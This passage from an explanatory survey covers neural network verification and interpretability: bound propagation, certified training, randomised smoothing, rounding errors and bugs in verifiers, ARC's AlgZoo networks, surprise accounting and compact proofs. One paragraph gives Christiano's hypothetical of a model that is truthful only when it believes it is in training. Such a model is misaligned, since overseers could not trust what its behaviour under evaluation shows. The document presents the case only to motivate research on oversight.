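Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Standard implementations of bound propagation store the weights and equally large tables of coefficients for the linear bounds on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two methods from large-model training for splitting this data between two GPUs.

One way to split the work across GPUs is to divide the weights and the coefficients among them. On a network with a single hidden layer of about a billion weights, this cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks, the method has to use interval arithmetic for some of the divided layers' bounds. The results remain sound but quickly become useless. In a network with six layers of 256 units, they differed from the single-GPU bounds by almost 800.

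The other method stores the weights in pieces and assembles each layer only when the calculation reaches it. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU, but reduces peak memory by only 34–39% on wide networks. It also worked with branch and bound, where it produced a complete proof for one CIFAR-100 classifier. With branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory, so dividing the weights doesn't remove the main limit.

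*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that extends proofs to video classifiers and graph networks, which work on data such as the connections in a power grid. The verifier can also prove a property for every setting of a layer's weights within a small range. This is useful because engineers often round a network's weights to save memory before they deploy it, and a proof about the original weights does not cover the rounded ones.

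In a test on handwritten digits, Tumlin and colleagues allowed each weight in one layer to move by 0.2% of the layer's range, about as much as rounding to 8 bits would move it. They could prove that 69 of 100 images kept their correct label, compared with 13 using an earlier method. The proofs require much more computation if several layers, or one wide layer, can vary. They cover the rounding of the weights but not the rounded arithmetic that a compressed network may use when it runs.

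Other work verifies a network together with the machine it controls. The property to be proved then concerns where the machine ends up after many decisions. A proof that ACAS Xu prevents collisions would have to be of this kind. The verifier has to track a whole set of possible positions through each decision and movement, and any overestimate of that set carries over to the next step. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), four tools attempted 12 problems of this type.

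All these networks are small compared with language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and about two million times as many as the vision transformers in the table. More memory would help verifiers handle the weights, but it wouldn't tighten the bounds, and loose bounds already limit what verifiers can prove about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

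### Training networks that are easier to prove

Developers can make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. In *certified training*, the program computes bounds on the network's outputs for all images within ε of each training example. It then calculates the loss from the worst scores those bounds allow, with the correct label's score as low as possible and the wrong labels' scores as high as possible. Interval arithmetic uses only simple operations, so gradient descent can reduce this loss too. This training tends to produce weights for which bounds that take little compute are fairly tight.

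Training on the loss from the bounds lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so many methods train on a mixture of that loss and the loss under attack. One of the sets in the 2026 competition uses six image classifiers trained this way, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change of up to ε alters the label. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network.

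| Images and largest change ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

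For changes of up to 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%. If the proofs are right, no attack within that limit can push the network's accuracy below this figure. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28% under attack at the same ε, but that is only an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it. A developer who wants a guarantee at this ε currently has to accept a network that misclassifies more than four in ten ordinary photographs.

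The first two rows show how the verifier can affect the choice of network. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard network, 60.28% against 66.04%. But if every query that timed out were provable, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier cannot prove this within the time limit.

Certified accuracy is also an average over test images. It suggests that a proof would succeed for about two-thirds of new CIFAR-10 photographs at 2/255, but it doesn't identify which ones. A user could run the verifier on each new photograph, but a successful proof would show only that nearby images all get the same label, not that the label is right.

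### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without calculating any bounds inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in 2019. They define a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. To label an input x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x and returns the label that f gives most often across noisy copies of x.

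Suppose f gives the noisy copies of x one particular label with probability p, and p is more than ½. Then g gives that same label to every input within a distance of

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the region with this label is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If x lies at distance d inside that boundary, a noisy copy of x stays inside with probability p = Φ(d/σ). Moving x straight towards the boundary lowers this probability, which reaches ½ after a distance of d = σ Φ⁻¹(p). For any other region with the same p, x can move at least as far before the probability falls to ½.

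Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from samples. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the rule for random tests gives p ≥ 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is 3.43σ, or about 0.86 when σ = 0.25. For an image made of 3,072 numbers, this radius covers changing every number at once by almost 4/255. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about 4.5σ.

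This is a stronger use of random tests than drawing photographs from a test set. The tester generates the noise, so the draws are independent and come from the right distribution. The theorem then turns a statement about random noise into one about every input in the ball, including those an attacker would choose. The method also treats f as a black box, so it works for a network of any size that can be run often enough.

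However, the certificate is only probabilistic, although testers usually choose a stricter confidence level than 95%. It also applies to g, not f. Each answer from g requires running f many times, and f must still recognise images under heavy noise. Larger values of σ extend the radius but make the images harder to recognise.

NNV3 offers another kind of probabilistic guarantee for networks too large for its exact methods. It samples inputs from the allowed region and uses conformal inference, a statistical technique, to calculate a range that should contain the outputs for a stated share of random inputs. Unlike the smoothing certificate, this guarantee allows rare counterexamples within the region, so it is closer to a random test than a proof.

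### Where proofs and real networks differ

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round. The formula

ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

equals x for every x from 0 to 5, so a verifier can easily prove that its output never exceeds 5. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, numbers of this size are always multiples of 8. When x is 5, the sum 100,000,005 becomes 100,000,008, and the network outputs 8.

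The problem in this contrived example also affects ordinary networks. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard described a method that exploits rounding errors to find counterexamples to robustness claims that a complete verifier had marked as proved. They also designed networks for which verifiers based on approximate bounds give wrong results. Such counterexamples occur where the proved margin is smaller than the rounding error, so a proof with a margin well above that error is much less vulnerable.

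A verifier can account for rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Anyone using the proof still has to know how the deployed network does its arithmetic, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result.

In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues point out, one verifier could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to lie strictly within the allowed inputs, and the organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of one program. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier kept its points, but the result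 could not count against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the program that runs the network.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. In 2026, the organisers marked at least one answer wrong for eight of the 13 tools on the regular sets, counting refutations without a valid counterexample as wrong. α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, NeuralSAT had 94 and a new tool called Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes its total partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Invalid counterexamples are easy to expose, but the organisers can reject a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

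The vision transformers show how serious this gap is. A tool called ACT got full marks by reporting proofs for all 200 queries, while no other tool did better than α,β-CROWN's 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. It gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The transformer set leaves out nearly all the queries for which an attack could find a counterexample, and its proposers warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

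Another tool, SobolBox, is not designed to be sound. It samples and optimises the outputs, and reports a property as proved if the range it observes does not violate that property. On 21 queries about image generators, the organisers credited it with nine proofs, one more than either of the top two verifiers, but marked two of its other answers wrong.

### Checking the verifiers

Queries with known answers make it possible to check a verifier without comparing it to others. Troxell and colleagues built 225 such queries around networks designed to be robust, and tested five verifiers on them. In one design, two units receive s + b and s + c, where b and c are constants and b is larger. The difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) can never be negative, which guarantees the right label, but a verifier that bounds each unit separately may compute a negative lower bound for the difference. In another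 design, the first layers map every allowed input to the same point, so the network gives the same answer for all of them, however large the later layers are.

| Verifier | Proved | Wrongly refuted | Timed out or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

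Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong refutations to numerical tolerances. Some occurred when they set ε to 99.9% of the distance to the nearest real counterexample, so a small error was enough to make that counterexample appear to be within ε.

Some of the known answers are less certain than others. For 22 queries about networks that compute polynomials, robustness requires that the boundary between the two labels never enters the allowed region. Troxell and colleagues checked this with a numerical search from 50 random starting points and kept each query for which the search found no crossing, so those 22 answers depend on the search rather than on a proof.

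All 225 properties are supposed to be true, so these queries also can't expose a false proof. Troxell and colleagues found one in a separate test that set ε slightly larger than the distance to a real counterexample. To prove that a picture of a cat keeps its label, a verifier must rule out every wrong label in turn. In one mode, a popular verifier reported only the result for the last label it checked. If a small change to the picture could change the label to "dog" but not "ship", and "ship" came last, the verifier reported that the network was robust. The developers have since fixed this.

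The competition now includes two sets of this kind. One encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and the other contains counterexamples hidden so that standard attacks are unlikely to find them. On the 60 queries in the second set, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. These sets can reveal bugs, but like any finite test they can't show that a verifier has none.

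Some researchers therefore apply formal verification to the verifiers themselves. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) studied the part of a verifier called VERAPAK that cuts the input region into smaller boxes. If this part lost a box, the verifier could declare a network safe without examining all of its inputs. It could also run forever, cutting a region on the boundary between two labels into ever smaller pieces that it can never settle. The researchers modelled the procedure in the verification language Dafny and proved that it always stops and that its cuts are correct.

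Davis and colleagues' proof assumes that the programs that examine each box are sound. It also uses real numbers, whereas VERAPAK is written in Python and rounds. For example, the upper edge of one box and the lower edge of the next come from slightly different calculations, so rounding could leave a tiny gap between them. Davis and colleagues rely on testing to find such mismatches between the proof and the program. They run the Python code on many generated inputs and check that the results meet the conditions they proved for the model.

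Users can avoid trusting the whole verifier by checking each result separately. The verifier writes out its proof, including the cases it used and the bounds for each, and a much smaller program checks that the cases cover every input and that the bounds are correct. Davis and colleagues cite a checker of this kind for Marabou that its developers have formally verified. If the checker is correct, it will reject any false proof caused by a bug in the search, though such a bug can still stop the verifier from finding a proof. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs that can be checked this way, although its organisers describe them as a long-term goal.

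## Reverse-engineering small networks completely

A verifier can prove a property of a network without explaining how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to use a network's weights and activations (the values of its units on a given input) to work out what algorithm it runs. A complete account would show where the network is right and where it fails. Quirke and colleagues described their adders well, but the parts they identified did not reproduce the network's full accuracy. Whether anyone has done better depends on what counts as complete.

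### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is a network that adds numbers modulo 113, so 112 + 1 gives 0. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and much later began to get the others right, a delay that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents each number as an angle. It turns a into the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, for which there are identities from school trigonometry:

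cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The network uses these two values to give each possible answer c a score of roughly cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the right answer would score only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, higher than the next-best answers. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, which separates the answers better because an answer close to the right one on one circle is usually further away on the others.

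The weights that encode the numbers consist almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies, as this algorithm requires. A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for about 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's internal calculation, its loss rose sharply, while removing other frequencies did no such harm. That is strong evidence for the algorithm, though it leaves the last 5% of the variance unexplained. (Nobody needs the explanation to find out whether this network is correct, because a computer can run all 12,769 pairs in moments.)

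Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can use a different algorithm. Some of their networks average the positions of a and b on the circle instead of adding the angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the midpoint identifies the answer. If a and b are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and provides little information, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. Researchers can tell the algorithms apart because averaging makes the scores depend on a − b as well as on a + b − c. Modest changes to the architecture were enough to switch a network from one algorithm to the other. An explanation of one trained network may therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

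### The ten-parameter network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, thinks researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases made up of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC mentions the work on modular addition as an earlier attempt at full understanding, but judges that the field is not close to understanding AlgZoo's networks in ARC's sense of the word.

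The networks that ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and must give the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a set of hidden units after each:

h ← ReLU(Wh + vx)

Here x is the new number, h is the list of hidden values, which starts at zero, and W and v contain weights. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into one score per position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. With d hidden units and n numbers, there are d + d² + nd parameters. The smallest network that ARC analyses has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has 10 parameters. With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one.

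Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. ARC can therefore rescale the units, without changing what the network computes, until the input weights are exactly +1 and −1. Call the hidden units r and s. The update then has the form

r ← ReLU(x − a·r + b·s)

s ← ReLU(−x + c·r − d·s)

where a and d are between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. The score for x₁ minus the score for x₀ is −p·r + q·s, with p and q positive. If this difference is positive, the network picks x₁.

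Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step r is x₀ and s is 0, so the second step gives r = ReLU(x₁ − a·x₀) and s = ReLU(c·x₀ − x₁). There are three cases:

- If x₁ is above c·x₀, only r is on. The network picks x₀, which is indeed the smaller number because c is at least 1.
- If x₁ is below a·x₀, only s is on, and the network correctly picks x₁.
- In between, both are on, and the difference in scores is (pa + qc)·x₀ − (p + q)·x₁. The network is right throughout this region only if the two coefficients are equal.

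A negative x₀ gives three similar cases, with b and d in place of c and a. So the plane of all possible pairs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. The signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer in four of them. In the two wedges that contain the line x₀ = x₁, whether the answer is right depends on how closely two coefficients match.

In the trained network they match to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the two numbers have the same sign and differ by less than about 0.05%. For example, if pa + qc is too large by 1 part in 2,048, the network classifies 1.0002 as the smaller number when it is given 1 and then 1.0002.

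The network's error rate can be calculated from geometry. ARC tests the network on numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so every direction in the plane is equally likely. The inputs it gets wrong fill two thin slivers along the line x₀ = x₁, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. Together they cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, so the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. ARC reports that the measured rate is very close to this.

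The network would pass 10,000 random tests with probability (1 − 1/13,000)^10,000, or about 46%. A perfect score would give a tester no sign of a fault, even though the network gets infinitely many inputs wrong. The analysis takes only a few arithmetic operations, whereas estimating the error rate as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. It also shows where the errors are, so the network is reliable if the two numbers are guaranteed to differ by at least 0.1%.

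The same analysis shows how to repair it. ARC sets a, b, c and d to 1 and makes every output weight +1 or −1. Whatever the sign of x₀, the hidden units after the first step satisfy r − s = x₀. The second step then gives

r = ReLU(x₁ − x₀), s = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

and the output weights turn these into the scores

(r − s, s − r) = (x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁)

The smaller number always gets the positive score, which proves the network correct for every pair of unequal real numbers. The proof also mostly holds on a computer, where rounding can change the size of x₁ − x₀ but not its sign. The exception is hardware that replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which would produce a tie. Many other settings of the ten weights would also be exact, because only two equalities have to hold. Training came very close to such a setting but did not reach it.

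### Counting surprises

It seems natural to say that ARC understands this network completely. To give the phrase a definite meaning, ARC uses a measure called *surprise accounting*, which it described in 2024 in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Surprise is measured in bits: an event with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ has n bits of it. The measure adds two quantities:

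total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the things that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second is how unlikely the network's behaviour would still be given only the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either output, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR gate adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate. But an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), and the total falls to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other. Checking this adds another 22 bits, one for each matching pair of features, but it leaves nothing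 to explain, because "A or not A" is always true. The total is then 23 bits.

For a trained network, ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the weights, also in bits. If the total is no larger, ARC calls the explanation a full understanding. The tally for the ten-parameter network is:

| Step in the explanation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the hidden units | 0 |
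| Check the signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Check whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1 | 4 |
| Deduce the six wedges | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in the four outer wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients match to 1 part in 2,048 in the two middle wedges | 22 |
| Surprise given the explanation | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

Rescaling and deduction add no bits to the count because they would work for any weights. ARC judges it plausible, but has not measured, that training applied about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to make the coefficients in the middle wedges nearly equal. The only firm limit is the number of bits in the weights, which is 320 if each weight takes up 32 bits.

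The tally is also debatable. The checks in the outer wedges look redundant, because the sizes of a, b, c and d already determine which coefficient is larger there, so a stricter count would give 36 bits. In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a reader asked a more general question: why should the OR gate count as exactly one bit? The post's author replied that this assumes a "somewhat arbitrary" reference class, in which every gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and that the issue was unresolved. A few bits hardly matter for a network this small, but such differences could matter more for a network whose explanation involves thousands of checks.

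Surprise accounting resembles the principle of minimum description length, which statisticians use to choose the simplest model that fits some data. Someone applying that principle to the circuit would replace it with one that outputs TRUE for every input. With surprise accounting, they would keep the original circuit and try to explain why it behaves as it does.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network that ARC describes has four hidden units and 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is 98.5% accurate. Each unit is either on or off for each number the network reads. That makes twelve on-or-off states and up to 4,096 combinations, compared with 16 for the smallest network. Going through every combination would take too many bits to count as an explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many cases together.

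This led to two estimates of the accuracy, one of which takes more computation than the other. ARC calls these *mechanistic estimates* because they come from reasoning about the weights instead of averaging over sampled inputs. The estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it was for the first network. The analysis again led to better hand-set weights, which give 99.99% accuracy.

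The third network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, and is 95.3% accurate. It has 160 on-off choices, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. At 32 bits each, its weights take up fewer than 14,000 bits, so an explanation that went through even a small fraction of the combinations would be far longer than the network itself.

ARC therefore looked for units with recognisable jobs. Units 2 and 4 depend hardly at all on the other units, and after rescaling they follow approximately these rules:

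unit 2 ← unit 2 + unit 4

unit 4 ← ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

Both rules use the old values on the right. If the inputs are 3, 7 and 5, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 4), then (7, 0). The sum of the two units is always the largest number so far, for the same reason that a + ReLU(b − a) is the larger of a and b. Three more units build on this pair. After each step, the five contain approximately:

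- unit 2: the largest number before the latest one
- unit 4: the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum
- unit 7: the largest number so far, minus the latest
- unit 6: the same, but leaving out the second most recent number
- unit 1: the same, but leaving out the third most recent number

Leaving out one number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. A full set of these "leave-one-out" maxima would therefore be very useful for the task. ARC hand-built a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten and reaches 99% accuracy. Each maximum also counts zero as one of the numbers, so the network loses the second-largest value when it is negative. This happens in the roughly 1.1% of random sequences where at most one of the ten numbers is positive.

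The explanation of the trained network covers only five of its 16 units. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so they do not separate into small groups. ARC also could not match most of the 16 units to units in its hand-built network, which has 22. The descriptions of the five units are approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated units. Such errors can matter a great deal, since the 10-parameter network's entire failure rate came from a mismatch of 1 part in 2,048.

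ARC considers the explanation incomplete because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Even a plausible account of every unit would not be enough without an account of how often the whole network errs. ARC has publicly challenged people to estimate the accuracy from the weights with an average squared error as small as random sampling achieves for the same amount of computation. Because one estimate could be close by luck, a method has to do well on average over many versions of the network, for instance with noise added to the weights. The challenge is an instance of ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that suitable mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling.

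### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

Two readers discussed the network in the comments on ARC's *AlgZoo*. One found that the largest and second-largest numbers so far, together with the time since the largest appeared, predict the signals reaching units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with an R² of 0.992, though nearer 0.95 for some subsets. This reader had not examined ten of the other units and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

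The other reader, Martin Keane, found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Disabling almost any unit lowered the accuracy sharply, so the 11 unexplained units are not redundant. Keane also found that the network behaves quite differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

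ARC asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the accuracy, by deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the network's activity. In response, Keane worked out which ReLUs are on at each step, which reduces the network to a separate linear calculation for each pair of positions. This was progress on the mechanism, but the response did not include an accuracy estimate.

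A commenter made a stronger claim in August 2026, reporting that they had computed the accuracy of all three networks from their weights. The comment appeared under *Returning to ARC*, a post in which Paul Christiano announced a return to the organisation as executive director. The error rate the commenter computed for the smallest network, 1 in 12,915, agrees with ARC's analysis. For the 432-parameter network, the commenter reported an accuracy of 0.953019 and said it exactly matched the result of random sampling.

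That perfect match is a reason for doubt. Even a million random samples would typically miss the true accuracy by about 0.0002, so an independent calculation should differ from them in the fourth decimal place. An exact match would be expected if both figures came from the same sampled inputs. In that case, the calculation would sort the observed errors into categories without predicting how often they occur. The commenter kept the code private and omitted the comparison of computation used that the challenge requires.

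In the same discussion, someone replying on ARC's behalf said that explaining the AlgZoo networks "would be a huge milestone for us". By November 2026, ARC's blog listed newer work on other estimation problems, including a contest on networks with random weights, but no solution to the AlgZoo problem.

### How much understanding safety work needs

One can object that this standard is much stricter than safety work requires. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, without any analysis of the weights. A method for detecting deception in a language model, or removing a dangerous habit, can work even if it leaves most of the model unexplained. Nanda came to favour this kind of "pragmatic" interpretability. In late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued that researchers should judge their work by measurable progress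 on concrete problems and put less weight on complete reverse-engineering. Quirke and colleagues' incomplete map gives this view some support, because it still identified the parts that handle long carries.

ARC released AlgZoo in response to this debate. Its first argument is for people who hope to explain large models completely. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who wants to understand a model with billions of parameters should first find it easy to understand one with a few hundred. This is hard to dispute, but it would not persuade pragmatists who never aimed for a complete explanation.

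Christiano's argument in *Returning to ARC* applies more widely. If nobody knows why a network works, nobody can tell which changes in its inputs would make it fail. For example, a model might score very well on training questions but tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. A full explanation of its score would include this dependence and so predict lower accuracy outside training, but a partial explanation could leave it out. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's approach as a backup for that case.

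The argument gives a good reason to want explanations that leave nothing out, but it does not show that anyone can find them, as Christiano concedes. ARC is betting that explaining a network is not much harder than training it, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The pragmatists could accept both estimates and still prefer to work on methods that are useful now.

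A person might not be able to read such an explanation, either. A commenter who asked what one would look like for a chess program was told that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out. It would not teach anyone chess. ARC accordingly describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as interpretability. Another commenter objected that even a perfect account of a model's computation would not determine which of its actions people should find acceptable. When a different commenter asked how an explanation would preserve the intended meaning of a property, someone replied on ARC's behalf that the current work concerns only precisely defined phenomena. ARC's ideas for properties that have no good definition are far from complete, so the problem of writing a specification remains.

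In one respect, ARC requires less than a verifier does. A proof has to bound every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question, and ARC thinks this makes proof unworkable for large networks. Its explanations may instead assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection, much as mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros although nobody has proved it. A newly discovered connection can therefore overturn the conclusion.

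## Proofs built from an explanation of the network

Before AlgZoo, ARC funded a project that did rely on proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small networks into proofs about the networks' accuracy. They also graded each explanation by how short the resulting proof was and how tight a bound it gave.

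Suppose we want to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of a finite set of inputs. Running the network on every input proves the exact figure, but the proof has to include a record of all those runs. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% needs no computation, because that is true of every network. Running the network on half the inputs and counting the rest as failures proves a lower bound of up to 50%. None of these proofs requires understanding how the network works, so an explanation helps only if it gives a better bound for the same amount of computation.

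Each proof combines a program that calculates a bound from the weights with a mathematical argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the bound weak but not false. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes, and doesn't include the time researchers spend studying the network beforehand. Gross and colleagues wrote the arguments on paper, though a computer could in principle check them.

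### The largest of four numbers

Researchers trained 151 transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, to give the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has a single attention layer with one head (one set of attention weights) and no MLP. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists.

In an interview, Gross says that running a network on all these lists takes about a minute (Filan, 2025, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*). But each extra number in the list multiplies the number of lists by 64, so lists of ten numbers would take over 100,000 years at the same speed.

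The networks produce their answer at the last position in the list. Attention gives each number a score, which rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. The networks then copy the numbers to their output in proportion to these weights. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the largest number gets only 53% of the weight, but if the other three numbers are 47, it gets 93%.

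One proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, splits the calculation into three paths: the attention scores, the copying of each number, and a direct connection from the last number to the output. Let m be the largest number in the list and c some wrong answer. Leaving aside the order of the numbers, the network prefers m to c if

Σ e^s(t) · (v(t) + d) > 0

where the sum runs over the four numbers t in the list. Here s(t) is the attention score of t, v(t) is how strongly copying t favours m over c, and d is how strongly the direct connection favours m over c.

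For a given largest number, last number and wrong answer, each term in this sum depends on only one number in the list. The total for 50, 10, 25, 31 is therefore halfway between the totals for 50, 10, 10, 31 and 50, 25, 25, 31. If the network is right on both of those lists, it must also be right on 50, 10, 25, 31.

The program therefore only has to examine fewer than 90,000 combinations, each made up of the largest number, the last number and one other number, which may appear more than once. The order of the numbers has a small effect in these networks, so the program assumes the least favourable order each time. It counts a list as correct if all the simpler lists derived from it pass.

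On average, this proves that a network is right on at least 95.31% of lists. The proof leaves the other 4.69% undecided, although the network gets most of them right. Ten thousand random tests would give a better estimate of accuracy, usually within 0.06 percentage points. But the proof guarantees that the network is right on every list it counts, which no sample can do. It also scales much better than running the network on every list. For lists of ten numbers, the work would grow only about sixfold, though the bound could be looser.

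According to Gross, the only part of the explanation this proof needs is that the network finds its answer by attending to a single number, and the proof can treat everything else as error.

### What shorter proofs lose

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: running every list, the cubic proof, and 100 "sub-cubic" variants that never loop over all three numbers at once. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

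| Proof | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without separating out averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Shortest listed, by growth rate | 2²¹ | about 28% |

The cubic proof lowers the bound by less than five percentage points and takes about four million times less computation. The bounds fall quickly for the sub-cubic proofs, because they have to bound parts of the calculation separately and so don't account for which values can occur together.

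Suppose that y is either 0 or 1. One part of the calculation contributes 10y, and another contributes 10(1 − y) plus something between −1 and 1. The total is always at least 9. If a program bounds each part separately, it gets 0 for the first and −1 for the second, a total of only −1, because it lets y be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. The program can avoid this by moving the second part's average for each y, 10(1 − y), into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the remainder is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

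This trick raises the networks' proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%. It helps only when some part of the network depends strongly on one number and hardly at all on another, which is the kind of fact an explanation supplies.

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof relies on an explanation by counting the quantities that someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully. Running the network on every list leaves about 2³⁰ such quantities, one for each of the 64 output scores on each list. The cubic proof leaves 2¹⁴ and most of the sub-cubic proofs leave about 2¹³, so shorter proofs tend to need more understanding of the network.

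The relationship is less neat among the sub-cubic proofs, which all take between 2²¹ and 2²² operations. In networks this small, using more of the explanation weakens the bound and barely reduces the number of operations. The reduction would be significant only in larger networks, because the number of operations grows more slowly with network size for the proofs at the bottom of the table.

### Why small leftovers ruin a bound

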